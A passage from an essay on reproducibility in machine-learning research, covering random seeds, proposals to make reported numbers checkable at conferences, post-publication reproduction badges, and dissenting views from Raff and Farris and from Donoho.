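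Wolter and Veeramacheneni also recommend fixing and recording random seeds, while Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible. The two recommendations are compatible. If researchers train a classifier with five seeds, publish all five, and report the average score with an error bar, others can repeat each run and see how much the score varies. If they fix only one seed, others can reproduce the run exactly but can't tell whether its score was lucky.

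Deterministic settings have the same limitation and also slow the program down. The slowdown is worth accepting when someone is looking for a bug or needs the two halves of a training system to agree exactly. For a comparison of two methods, it is usually better to use the computing time for more seeds. At a 62% slowdown, the time needed for 16 ordinary runs is enough for about ten deterministic ones.

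### Checking numbers without rerunning the experiment

Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that conferences which cannot enforce reproducibility should at least make reported numbers checkable. For each experiment behind a main claim, authors would submit the training logs, a file with the model's outputs and the script that calculates the score from them. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper, and one reviewer would run the script. The conference would then publish a rating next to the paper, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "inconsistent". If the authors promised code, someone would check before the conference opened that the link led to it. Authors who could not provide the files, for instance because the data were private, would have to explain why.

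For the animal classifier, the output file would contain 9,800 predictions, the script would return 94.0%, and the paper would probably get a good rating. An attentive reviewer might notice that the public test set has 10,000 photographs and ask about the missing 200. But the reviewer would not learn about the untuned baseline unless the authors also submitted the logs of their 60 tuning runs. The check is meant to catch copying mistakes, faulty scoring scripts and invented numbers, not unfair comparisons. Hicsonmez and colleagues also admit that it would miss much data leakage and that a dishonest author could forge the files, but they argue that it would make cheating harder to do and harder to excuse if discovered.

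The time each check takes matters because reviewers already have too much to do. Five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes to check a short script and between 45 minutes and an hour to check a longer one. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. Spending an hour on each would take more than 13 years of full-time work. Checking only the papers that reviewers already wanted to accept would cut this by about three-quarters. A test with five people is too small to show how many errors reviewers would find, but conference organizers could measure that in a trial on a few hundred papers, some with planted mistakes.

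López-Moreno and colleagues would have papers reproduced after publication, when there is no deadline. Any research group could choose a published paper, test its claims and send the journal or proceedings a report. The report would list the claims checked, compare the old and new results, and give the hardware, software, seeds, range of settings and acceptable margin of error. Reviewers would judge whether the evidence was good enough, without rerunning the experiments. Each paper could earn one badge for a reproduction with the authors' code and another for an independent reproduction, with a link to the report. If a report showed that the results did not hold, the original authors could respond. The journal would link a confirmed failure to the paper and consider a correction or retraction.

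The limit of two badges per paper is meant to discourage people from all testing the same famous papers. López-Moreno and colleagues expect some groups to submit fake reports and propose to investigate anyone whose badge turns out to be undeserved. For now, they prefer that people rather than AI agents test the papers, because a person is accountable for the verdict. They suggest a first trial in which one journal invites reports on five to ten papers over six months and records how long everyone spends.

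One weakness of the proposed badges is that they would reward only complete verifications. Gundersen and colleagues finished every experiment in three of the 22 papers they tried to reproduce, so most of their work would have earned no badge. Volunteers would learn to choose small papers that take few resources to reproduce. A badge that named the confirmed claims would give readers more information and reward partial work too.

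### Two dissents

Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without their authors' code, and Andrew Farris argue in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2023) that forcing authors to submit code may do harm and that conferences have little evidence that their measures work. Working code lets people use a method without understanding it, so a poor explanation can go uncorrected because nobody relies on it. Schaeffer's group credits Raff and Farris with piecing together the history of Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The 2014 paper that introduced it has nearly 14,000 citations, but a reader would have to search old online comments to learn that one of its two authors has said the other's results were not reproducible.

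Some of the evidence supports Raff and Farris's view that a link to code is no substitute for an explanation. Raff's attempts to reproduce papers succeeded far more often when the papers were readable, and the agents in *ReproBridge* did much better once someone had written down what the authors' files left out, even though all the papers had code. But code also exposes errors that a clear paper can hide. Kapoor and Narayanan found the leakage in the civil-war studies only because the authors had shared their files, and agents in RECLAIM reproduced fewer results when they had no code to start from. Raff and Farris are right about the need for an explanation, which is a reason for reviewers to judge it separately but only a weak reason to stop asking for code.

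The statistician David Donoho is more optimistic about the field. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), he attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to researchers sharing their data, sharing their code, and competing on public benchmarks with agreed scoring rules. Where researchers do all three, anyone can rerun a rival's work within hours and try to improve on it, which scientists in most other fields cannot do. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and expects other sciences to work this way eventually.

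The rebuilt ImageNet test fits this account, because years of open competition on one set of photographs had ranked the models correctly. Sharing has also become much more common, but many papers still come without usable code, and a full rerun can cost thousands of dollars. Open competition also does not prevent unfair comparisons, because benchmarks record the score a team achieved but not how hard it tuned the baseline. Donoho evidently sees a need for correction too, since he signed the proposal for a refutations track a year after the essay appeared.
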